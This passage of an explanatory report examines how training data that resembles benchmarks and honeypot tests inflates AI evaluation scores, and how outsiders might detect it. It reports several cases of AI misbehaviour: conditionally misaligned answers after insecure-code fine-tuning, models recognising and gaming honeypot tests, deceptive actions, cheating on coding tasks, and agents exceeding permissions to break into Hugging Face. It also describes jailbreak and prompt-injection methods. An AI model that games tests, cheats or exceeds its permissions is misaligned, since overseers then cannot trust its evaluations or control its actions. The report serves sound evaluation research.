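A model can also pass a standard test because the test doesn't include the circumstances in which the model misbehaves. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

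Under the standard evaluation, the repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers added instructions resembling those in the original coding data, the model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, but still only 0.41% of the time. Two of the eight test questions produced the clearest failures.

The repair data in this experiment was general safety training, so lookalike data did not cause the result. But the result does show why testers benefit from knowing a model's training history. A tester who knew about the insecure code would know to try the questions with coding instructions. Similarly, a tester who knew that a developer had trained a model on workplace blackmail stories could spend less time on workplaces and blackmail, and try temptations that the stories left out.

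### When direct training makes sense

Training directly on cases like those in a test is sometimes the right fix. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. They object to it for blackmail because they see blackmail in a honeypot as a symptom of a much broader failure, which a narrow fix might leave in place.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison but answers when someone asks for the same instructions as a bedtime story. A developer could write thousands of dangerous requests that use this trick, train the model to refuse them, and then test it on new ones. The training and test data would be very similar, but that wouldn't spoil the result, because the developer wants to know whether the bedtime-story trick still works.

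The result would be misleading if the developer presented it as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks in general, because someone could still ask for the recipe as a play or in a made-up code. The jailbreak benchmarks that Chen and colleagues chose include several kinds of attack, such as role-play, rewording and strings of characters added to the request. A developer can use a test of one trick to support a claim about that trick, but would need to test attacks that the training did not cover before making a claim about jailbreaks in general.

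Developers can rarely limit their claims to the honeypot scenario itself, because the result matters only as a sign of how the model would treat a real person when it has real power to do harm. The more closely the training data resembles that scenario, the more the developer needs evidence from cases that look different and that the model does not recognise as tests.

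## Can outsiders detect lookalike data without being told?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model does suspiciously well on a benchmark, but they can rarely show that lookalike data is the reason. The best methods for finding lookalikes search the training data, which few developers publish. Methods that need only the model mostly look for traces of particular test items, which a model trained on lookalikes may not contain.

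The table shows how far down the ladder of closeness each kind of method reaches.

| Method | What the tester needs | Copied item | Reworded item | New item on the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match runs of words | Training data | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Search by meaning, then have a language model judge the matches | Training data | Yes | Usually | Only if solving it also solves a test item |
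| Compare what two texts would teach a model | Training data and a model's weights | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Look for a marker planted in the test | The model | If the marker was copied too | No | No |
| Test whether the model has seen an item | The model, usually with its word probabilities | Sometimes | Weakly | No |
| Compare scores on the test and on fresh items like it | The model's answers | Often | Sometimes | No |
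| Compare scores on the test and on a different test | Answers from this model and others | Often | Often | Sometimes, but other causes look the same |

### Methods that search the training data

#### Matching words

Most published filters look for a run of consecutive words or characters that appears in both a training text and a test item. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

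The problem about Maya's pencils has 25 words, so it contains 13 overlapping runs of 13 words. A copy with different line breaks shares all of them. The paraphrase that begins "Pencils come 12 to a box" shares at most four words in a row ("Maya buys 4 boxes"). The problem about Omar's crayons follows the original sentence by sentence, but its longest shared run is "Each box holds". The problem about the baker's rolls shares only "How many". A filter that looked for four-word runs would catch the paraphrase, but it would also delete every word problem that ends with "does she have left".

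Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, that word matching can miss test items that a language model has reworded or translated. For example, a search for ten-word runs missed a reworded GSM8K problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. Models trained on such rewordings scored about as high as GPT-4 on three benchmarks. Word matching also wrongly flagged two different questions about group theory as a match because both offered the same list of true-or-false answers.

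#### Searching by meaning

To search by meaning, a tester turns each text into a vector and measures how close the vectors are. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The problem about the baker's rolls should score fairly close to the one about Maya's pencils, but so will many harmless word problems. If the tester counts only very close texts as duplicates, the search misses some lookalikes, but a looser cut-off flags text that has nothing to do with the test.

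Yang and colleagues therefore used the vectors only to retrieve the training texts most similar to each test item, then asked a strong language model whether any was a rewording. In CodeAlpaca, a synthetic training set written by GPT-3.5, they found rewordings of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval. They took this as a sign that generators can contaminate training data without anyone intending it.

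Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same two steps to Olmo 3's training data on a larger scale. For each test item, they took the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, then kept either the 100 closest of those or 100 chosen at random. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the ones it flagged. Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data.

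Finding the duplicates required looking well beyond the closest match. For Codeforces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems. No similarity threshold would have cleanly separated duplicates from other texts either. Almost no pairs with a similarity score below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task and at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. It did worse on harder training problems that contain the test problem, missing 16.5% of them for MBPP and, as mentioned earlier, 30.4% for Codeforces.

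Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. But false alarms raise the figures, and they add up when a judge reads hundreds of candidates per problem. They hardly matter for MBPP, where about 40% of the close matches were real duplicates. For Codeforces, the search confirmed only 1,150 pairs across 468 problems. With 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about that many by mistake. The recheck should have removed many errors, and the judge accepted none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but that sample had only 23 such pairs. The 100% figure for MBPP is therefore more reliable than the 76% figure for Codeforces.

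#### Why published filters miss so much

Many of the duplicates shared very little wording with the test item. In 63.2% of the Codeforces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems had different descriptions but the same algorithm. In one MBPP exercise, for example, the task is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its match in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The first problem becomes the second if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Another match was a line of Python that sorts a dictionary, under a comment in Chinese.

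Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs to see how many each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word match, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

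The results show how little these filters would add to the filtering the Olmo team had already done. They may understate what the filters catch in raw text, because the closest copies may have been gone before the search began. Even so, a developer that reports running one of these filters has said almost nothing about semantic duplicates.

A better filter may be possible. The researchers trained two open models on the judge's labels. The one for Codeforces found 84% of the duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the other pairs. But duplicates made up a quarter of that set. If only one candidate in 200 were a duplicate, the same error rates would produce nearly two false alarms for every duplicate found.

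Even a perfect search for duplicates would miss a lot of lookalike data. The problem about the leaking tank duplicates nothing in GSM8K, so a judge that looks for duplicates should not flag it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) has a broader category, "domain-level contamination", that would include much of this data. It defines this as training on items from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark.

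A developer's definition of contamination may exclude lookalike data. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, describes searching the fine-tuning data by meaning, which most filters don't do, but its contamination count excludes "semantically related but independently constructed examples." Under that rule, a developer could write 30,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K and correctly report no contamination.

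#### Comparing what texts teach

Gradient similarity comes closer to measuring whether training on one text prepares a model for another. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's weights that would make it better at predicting a given text. If two texts have nearly the same gradient, training on either one changes the model in nearly the same way, even if their wording differs. The tester computes a gradient for each training text and test item, compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, and compares the lists by cosine similarity.

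Thankaraj and colleagues found that this method detected benchmark-specific training better than filters based on text vectors, though imperfectly. One possible reason is that gradients depend heavily on a text's format. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared synthetic questions and answers generated from two unrelated datasets, one of them about patient records. The two sets had an average gradient similarity of at least 0.94, while questions and documents generated from the same dataset scored no more than 0.26.

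A tester who relied on gradients alone might therefore flag almost any question-and-answer data as an imitation of a question-and-answer benchmark. This sensitivity to format is partly useful, because training on a format can by itself raise a model's score. But the tester would still need to distinguish data that imitates a specific benchmark from other question-and-answer data.

All these searches require the training data. Even though Olmo 3's data is published, Spiesberger and colleagues did not cover the newest kind of synthetic data, which comes from reinforcement learning environments. An assessor with the confidential access that Apollo Research proposes could run the same searches on a closed model's data, but other outsiders would have only the model itself as evidence.

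### Methods that look for traces in the model

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, which researchers measure as lower perplexity. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, combined perplexity with a completion test. They cut each benchmark item off at five points and checked whether the model continued it exactly. They repeated the test on paraphrased versions of the benchmark. In their example, a model completes 38.47% of the sequences from the original and 21.52% of those from the paraphrases, a relative fall of 44%.

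If a model does much worse on reworded problems than on the originals, that suggests it knows the original wording. The small model Qwen-1.8B completed every tested five-token sequence in 223 GSM8K training problems and 25 MATH test problems. But the gap shrinks if the developer trained on rewordings, because the original wording is then no longer especially familiar to the model. Xu and colleagues list this among the obstacles to detection, since outsiders don't know whether a developer has paraphrased or reformatted benchmark data.

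Prompting a model to reproduce a dataset has the same weakness. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this method can't detect contamination by paraphrase. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a test for paraphrased items that needs only the model's answers. Its score runs from 0.5, for no evidence, to 1, for definite memorization. But a model that had learned a problem type from thousands of new examples might not have memorized any test question in any wording, so this test could well fail to flag it.

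#### Planted markers

Benchmark designers can also put a unique "canary" string in their files to help detect whether a model has trained on them. If a model gives an unusually high probability to the canary string in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, it has probably trained on the benchmark's files. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) notes that this method catches accidental copying but not copying by a developer who deliberately removes the string.

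Watermarks are harder to remove. The test's designer chooses between equivalent wordings according to a secret rule, which leaves a statistical pattern that a model may learn. But the pattern is in the wording, so thorough rewriting should weaken it, and items generated from only a description of the test would not contain it.

#### How well these tests work on copies

Tests of whether a model was trained on a benchmark are unreliable even when the developer used the benchmark's own items. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading methods on 25 models. Where they knew what the models had trained on, 201 of 335 outcomes (60%) were correct.

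LLM Dataset Inference combines weak signs of familiarity, such as low perplexity, across many items. It compares the suspect items with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. In the first experiment, on models with well-documented training data, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. It did worse on Olmo 2, where it wrongly flagged the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, as data the model had trained on. The researchers had used the benchmarks' test portions for comparison, and these may differ in difficulty or style from the training portions. The method apparently counted that difference as a sign of familiarity.

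Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a language model to continue documents in the style of the suspect dataset, then tests whether the audited model predicts the real endings better than the generated ones. With 2,000 documents, about the size of a typical benchmark, the generated endings were easy to tell from real ones by the text alone. This difference hid any sign that the audited model had seen the real endings in training, and the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 when the generator was trained on far more text.

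The third method, CoDeC, shows the model another item from the dataset before the item it is testing. An example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material, so if it makes the model less confident, the model may have memorized the dataset. In the first experiment, CoDeC classified every dataset as one the model had trained on, whether or not it had, so it was right exactly half the time.

This failure may be useful for finding lookalike data. CoDeC seemed to respond to a model's familiarity with a kind of text, which training on imitations should produce. It might therefore detect heavy training on imitations that the other two methods would miss, although the study did not test this. It would not show where the familiarity came from.

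Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings and models of up to 27 billion parameters. Tuning might improve the results, and larger models might behave differently. They conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of training data. They were testing for copied datasets, which are easier to detect than imitations, so there is even less reason to rely on these tests to find imitations.

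#### When a test finds nothing

A test may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of exposed items that a test can detect:

> Smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant 2.486 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real exposure.

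If e is 0.5, a test of 1,000 items can detect exposure once the model has seen about 16% of the benchmark. If rewording cuts e to 0.1, the model must have seen about 79%. These values of e are invented, but it is realistic that rewording would lower e. When Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on reading-comprehension questions, word-for-word copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases, then copies with shuffled word order. The formula is only a rough guide, and it proved unreliable at the small sample sizes it gave.

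Data made from a template is even harder to detect this way, because the method relies on a difference between seen and unseen items. When Olmo was trained on half of MuSR's murder mysteries, its accuracy rose about equally on both halves. If practice makes every item equally familiar, e is zero, and no number of test items is enough to detect the training.

### Methods that compare scores

Other methods check whether a model's benchmark score is higher than its other results would predict, without testing what it has memorized. Rewording the training data is not enough by itself to evade these methods, because they measure only whether the gain carries over to other tests, but they depend on a fair comparison.

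#### Fresh items

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how much work went into GSM1k, the set of new problems that Scale AI compared with GSM8K. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and, without using a language model, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. After checks on the answers and their size, 1,205 problems remained.

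The researchers then tested whether the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Other people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So there was no obvious innocent explanation if a model did much worse on GSM1k. The largest drops in accuracy were about 8%.

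The care taken to match GSM8K also makes GSM1k a poor test for lookalike data. Its writers imitated GSM8K problems by hand, and a generator produces the same kind of imitation when a developer shows it GSM8K problems and asks for more.

A model that shows a gap on GSM1k may still be able to reason. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

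#### Predicting the score from other models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect. In their definition, a model is contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated and the gain does not generalise, whatever its developer did. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a reference test, which can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of new items like it, or a different benchmark of the same ability.
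2. Run a group of other models on both tests and fit a curve that predicts the benchmark score from the reference score.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's benchmark score.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and check by repeated resampling whether chance could explain the difference.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test and 72% on the benchmark. Other models that score 60% on the reference test score about 37% on the benchmark, so 35 points are unexplained. Unlike a direct comparison of the two scores, the curve corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two tests.

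The researchers tested ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated, some with original test items and some with rewordings. Using new synthetic items as the reference, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of them, compared with 71% for the best rival method. The one model it missed had gained only about 5 points.

This is the most encouraging detection result so far, but the models had trained on versions of particular test items. A model trained on the whole problem type would probably do well on the new synthetic items too. To catch it, the tester has to compare its scores across different benchmarks, which gives ambiguous results. By this comparison, Phi-2's score on GSM8K was 36 points higher than expected from its MathQA score. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that much of the gap came from the tests' formats, since GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and MathQA requires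 an immediate choice between answers.

ConStat's result also depends on what other developers do, because it measures how far a model exceeds the norm set by the reference models. If most of the reference models' developers also trained on imitations of GSM8K, the norm would be inflated too, and no model would stand out.

#### The audit of 46 models

The audit by Thankaraj and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on released models. The audited models showed patterns similar to those in the experiments, which suggests that narrow gains also occur in released models.

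The Inflation Score is less useful for accusing a particular developer. In an experiment, it compares a model with a baseline that did not receive the extra data. Released models rarely come with such a baseline, so an outside auditor has to use a substitute, such as an older version or a rival model. The substitute will differ in other ways too, so an auditor who sees the same pattern in a released model still has to rule out other causes.

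*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a question in its original wording but answer a paraphrase correctly. Memory of the original cannot explain that, so some of the score drops on reworded questions that testers attribute to contamination may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

The evidence on agents is similarly uncertain. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well agents found the right file to work on in benchmark tasks and in matched control tasks. The agents did better on the benchmark tasks by every main estimate, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out chance. According to the paper, even a clear difference would not identify contamination as the cause.

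### What only the developer knows

Suppose an auditor finds that a model scores 12 points higher on a coding benchmark than its other results predict. The developer may have generated thousands of tasks from the benchmark's description, or bought training environments without knowing that the seller had modelled them on the benchmark. Or it may have used no lookalike data, and instead trained many versions of the model and released the one with the best score. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that such selection could explain the inflated scores of some models at the top of a public leaderboard.

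The auditor cannot distinguish these cases by the score, but might be able to with the developer's records. These could show what instructions the generator received, which supplier sold the environments and how often staff checked the benchmark while choosing the data. Only the developer can search all the data for accidental resemblance without asking permission.

Outsiders can't reliably infer the amount of lookalike data from the size of the gap either. In the experiments on Olmo, semantic duplicates raised scores by about 20 points on MuSR but hardly at all on ZebraLogic. A small gap could result from a large amount of ineffective data, or from data that also raised the control score.

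Lookalike data is even harder for outsiders to detect when the evaluation is a honeypot test. Developers often keep their scenarios private, so nobody else can write matched versions or run other models on them. If an assessor writes a new honeypot and the model behaves well in both that one and the developer's, the model may be safe or may have recognised both as tests. The assessor would learn more by searching the training data.

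Outside tests could still help keep developers' disclosures accurate. If a model shows a large unexplained gap on a benchmark its developer did not disclose imitating, an auditor has a specific reason to ask for the records. After building their own detector, Xu and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a public form stating whether they used benchmark data and whether they augmented it.

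## What developers disclose now

Developers publish long reports on how they test their models but usually write little about how closely the training data resembled the tests. When a developer does disclose synthetic data made to resemble a test, the disclosure may appear far from the affected score or months after the model's release. Some recent disclosures are more useful and are only a sentence or two long.

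### Published overlap figures

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at 30 models and found information on train-test overlap for 9 of them. The developers of 4 had released the training data under open licences, so anyone could measure the overlap. The developers of the other 5 had published their own figures and described how they calculated them. The researchers then contacted developers and obtained information about 3 more models, leaving 18 with none. Since a request was sometimes enough, habit may explain some developers' silence more than secrecy does.

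The count concerns copied test items, so it overstates what readers could learn about training data that imitates tests. Outsiders can search open training data for both copies and imitations. A published figure covers only what the developer's method can find, and most methods look for matching words, so they can miss imitations. Any of the 5 developers that published figures could have generated thousands of imitations of a benchmark without mentioning them.

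### Anthropic's honeypot disclosures

The best-documented disclosure of synthetic training data made to resemble evaluations is Anthropic's, about its training on synthetic honeypots. The details appeared in four documents over about seven months.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model took two deceptive actions in about 52,000 honeypot runs. Both happened when the model was not using extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before it answers. In the same passage, Anthropic warned that the model's awareness of tests made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict, but did not mention that it had trained the model on similar scenarios.

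Other parts of the card contained clues. Eleven pages before the result, Anthropic wrote that it had expanded its safety training to cover behaviours "broadly similar to some of those tested here". Five pages later, it noted that during training, the model's remarks about tests came mostly from environments about "higher-stakes agentic alignment issues".

The clearest statement came 17 pages after the result, in a list of datasets for a study of the model's internal activity. Anthropic described one of them, a set of synthetic honeypots, as "very similar to ones we used in training". But this set was separate from the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests behind the headline figure, which had their own entries in the list with no remark about training. A careful reader could suspect that the training had covered scenes like those in the tests, but could not be sure.

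A reader who did suspect it could find a rough control in the same card. Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which another model acts out a much wider range of situations. On the audits' main measure of misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 4.5 did more than 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the almost complete one on the honeypots. Evaluation awareness was a problem in the audits too, since the model refused or called out suspicious scenarios in about 13% of transcripts, but they were still the better guide to how much safer the model had become.

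#### Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic handled the same tests differently in October 2025, in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote that evaluation awareness had "largely invalidated" the three honeypot scenarios, and it withheld the full results. It still reported that the model had behaved almost perfectly, with a handful of edge cases, because a bad result would have been a warning sign even if the model suspected a test.

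This was a sensible way to treat a result that Anthropic no longer trusted. But the card's sections on alignment testing did not mention honeypot training, which was a likely reason the tests had failed. Readers who learned of the failure might reasonably have concluded that the model was just perceptive.

The omission also affected other evidence in the card. Anthropic did not study Haiku 4.5's internal activity, and relied partly on encouraging results from such a study of Sonnet 4.5 for reassurance. A reader who knew that both models had trained on honeypots would have seen that Sonnet 4.5 was a relevant comparison, but also that it was susceptible to the same problem.

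#### The later statements

In November 2025, Anthropic stated that it had never trained Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots, and gave the earlier blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as examples. It explicitly contrasted the model with Sonnet 4.5 in this respect. Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 card had previously had to infer that Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such prompts. They could now be confident of it, but only if they also read the Opus 4.5 card. The statement did not cover Haiku 4.5.

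In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on synthetic data made to resemble evaluations.

| Date | Document | What a reader could know about honeypot training |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 card | Likely for Sonnet 4.5, if the reader combined remarks from several sections |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 card | Nothing about Haiku 4.5 |
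| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 card | Confirmed for Sonnet 4.5 and ruled out for Opus 4.5 |
| May 2026 | *Teaching Claude Why* | Confirmed for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and ruled out for Anthropic's other released models |

Anthropic deserves some credit, because outsiders know about the honeypot training only through its own publications. In September 2025 it also did not fully understand where the model's awareness of tests came from, but it could have disclosed the training without understanding its effect. A sentence beside the headline figure, such as "we trained this model on synthetic scenarios similar to these tests", would have been enough. A regulator could then have discounted the result on the day of release and asked how the model behaved in situations unlike the training scenarios.

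#### A disclosure next to the score

Anthropic made a similar disclosure elsewhere in the Opus 4.5 card, where it reported how often its models engaged in reward hacking. One test used difficult coding problems on which earlier models had often cheated, and Anthropic said in the test's description that the problems came from its own training distribution. It reported the results beside those for tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, where a model should give up and explain why.

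| Test | Cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 | Cheating by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems from the training distribution | 14% | 0% |
| Impossible tasks | 80% | 55% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 45% | 35% |

Opus 4.5 stopped cheating on the familiar kind of problem, with a rate of 0%, but still cheated on more than half of the impossible tasks. Familiarity may not be the main reason for the difference, because a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating. But readers can see immediately from the two results that the 0% applies only to the familiar kind of problem.

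### Anthropic's account of its filters

For ordinary benchmarks, a developer may describe how it tried to remove test items from the training data. The Opus 4.5 card was Anthropic's first in six to have a section on capability scores, and in it Anthropic described three filters:

- The first removed any document that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from an evaluation. This works best for multiple-choice tests.
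- The second was for longer test items. It compared runs of 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and removed documents in which more than 40% of the runs overlapped with an evaluation.
- The third removed files with canary strings, such as those in Terminal-Bench, sometimes along with associated documents.

Staff then searched the remaining data for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks. They found little contamination for many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

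These rules are specific enough that a reader can work out what they would miss. A web page with four copied maths problems and their answers would pass the first filter. The problem about the baker's rolls would pass all three, and so would nearly all the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues used to test Anthropic's filter. The canary filter would remove Terminal-Bench's own files but not new tasks written in the same format.

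#### The leaked competition problems

Anthropic also reported a failure. One problem in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, concerned subsets of the divisors of 2025. Opus 4.5 made a mistake in its working and arrived at two numbers whose sum is 60,671. It then gave the sum as 237, the correct answer to the problem, which it had probably memorized.

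Anthropic investigated and found that its filters had left rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% on the 2025 problems without tools. In the same passage, Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score, but did not estimate by how much. Anyone who reads the score there will also see the warning, unlike the remark about honeypots in the Sonnet 4.5 card.

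Comparisons with other models are even less certain. Anthropic considerably improved its methods for Humanity's Last Exam, partly by marking an answer wrong if the model had found it online. It noted that these changes might affect the scores of its older models, and that it could not speak for other companies' methods. A chart of these scores can therefore compare models that had different amounts of help.

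This account covers test material that entered the training data despite Anthropic's efforts, but not data that Anthropic made on purpose. Anthropic lists "data generated internally at Anthropic" among the training data in the card, but does not say whether any of it resembled a benchmark. Anthropic was a little more specific in the Haiku 4.5 card, noting that some fine-tuning data contained reasoning text from earlier models. That gives the origin of the data, but a reader of a benchmark score also needs to know what the data looked like.

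#### The ARC-AGI correction

Anthropic named one benchmark that it had trained on directly. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, it reported training on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the older version of the abstract puzzle benchmark. According to a correction dated 24 November 2025, Anthropic had actually mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a reshuffled selection of both. The published scores came from a semi-private set of puzzles that the model had not trained on.

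The public puzzles aren't synthetic, so they are not lookalike data. But they have the same format as the semi-private ones, so training on them raises the same question about what the score means. Anthropic gave readers the main facts they need to answer it by disclosing that the model was trained for ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 80.0%, and had no specific training for ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 37.6%. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so the gap between the scores does not measure the effect of that training.

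Anthropic had to make a correction because it had misdescribed which part of a famous benchmark it used, even though it had used the benchmark deliberately. Developers are likely to make more mistakes when they describe accidental resemblance across a whole training set, or environments bought from several suppliers. They need a procedure for correcting disclosures and telling readers when they have done so.

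#### What open data adds

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can find mistakes the developer missed. Spiesberger and colleagues found the copied ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data this way, and could identify the training stage and the minimum share of items affected before the Olmo team fixed the error.

In the AIME case, by contrast, Anthropic found the leak itself after noticing odd answers, and outsiders have only its description of what remained. They cannot check how many problems leaked or whether similar material from other benchmarks is still in the data. Anthropic found the leak partly because Opus 4.5 gave incorrect working for answers it had memorized. If the working had been plausible, this clue would not have existed.

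Readers can search open data for near-copies of test items, but they may not be able to tell why the developer included them. A reader who finds 30,000 word problems in a dataset still benefits from a note saying whether someone generated them from GSM8K.

### System cards in 2026

More recent system cards are still brief about training data in general. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a few short paragraphs long. OpenAI wrote that it trained the model on diverse datasets, filtered them, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The section does not mention synthetic data or decontamination. Anthropic has acknowledged using synthetic data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

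OpenAI disclosed more useful information alongside some of its safety results. To test resistance to known jailbreaks, it used prompts that other models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that had not produced any training data, and the other half presumably came from attackers that had. Separate scores for the two halves would show how much of the model's resistance depends on having been trained on prompts from the same attacker. OpenAI also pointed out that the older models were bound to do worse, since the prompts were designed to defeat them. For its longer tests, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, OpenAI used attackers that were "quite different" from those in training.

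The resemblance is closer in the tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks from an automated system called GPT-Red and also tested it with GPT-Red evaluations. Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacks in these evaluations, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the training and the test in the same section, so readers can see the link between them. OpenAI also ran tests with Gray Swan, a company that develops its own attacks, and those results are a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

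#### A perfect score on a new honeypot

OpenAI had a similar problem to Anthropic's with another of Astra's results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. The company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and that Astra never did. Transformer, a publication about AI, questioned this "seemingly perfect score" and noted that the test essentially recreated the conditions behind the break-in.

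A developer that has just had such an incident has good reason to train against it, and the training scenarios could easily resemble the test. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how its honeypot evaluation related to training and to the incident. The revision also clarified which alignment evaluations OpenAI had built after training, and expanded the warning that a lack of observed failures does not show the model is reliable in all settings.

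It helps to know when a developer built a test, because nobody can have written training data to imitate a test that did not exist yet. The date alone doesn't rule out lookalike data, since training data and a test that drew on the same incident could still resemble each other. Even so, OpenAI clarified the relationship between the training data and the test within a week, in the same document as the results. Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 card had to wait about two months and look in another model's card.

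Besides the perfect score, the Astra card reports a result from a less staged test. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was large on the broader measure and almost complete on the honeypot. The two results measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the honeypot result is inflated. But the simulation is probably the better guide to how Astra behaves in ordinary work.

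#### Technical reports on open models

Developers of open models sometimes describe their synthetic data in much more detail so that other researchers can build on their methods. The reports on Tulu 3 and GLM-5 contain enough detail for a reader to notice that the synthetic data resembles IFEval and Terminal-Bench, and to look for different tests of the same skills.

Developers write these reports for researchers, and someone choosing a model may see only a table of scores. Developers could give that reader most of the benefit of disclosure by adding a note beside each benchmark that their synthetic training data imitated.

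### What outside assessors can see

Assessors with access to a developer's records could supply some of the missing information, but testing the finished model is not enough. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both noticed how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test, but neither of their summaries in the model's card, published by Anthropic, mentions honeypot training. Knowing about that training would have helped readers interpret the behaviour.

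Assessors gained closer access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which could plausibly extend to training data. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, which may or may not include examining fine-tuning data or reinforcement learning environments.

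An assessor that finds lookalike data also has to be free to report it. Both companies can require some redactions, which could easily include details of training data.

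## Rules proposed and in force

European law requires developers to publish some facts about their synthetic training data, but not whether the data resembles a test. Some voluntary standards and researchers' proposals come closer to covering this, but a developer could satisfy most of them without mentioning test-like data that contributed to a score.

Two hypothetical cases show what each rule covers. In the first, a developer gives a language model some GSM8K problems, has it write 30,000 more in the same style, trains a model on them and advertises that model's GSM8K score. In the second, a developer trains a model on thousands of invented workplace honeypots, then reports that the model passed a honeypot test.

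### The EU's public training summary

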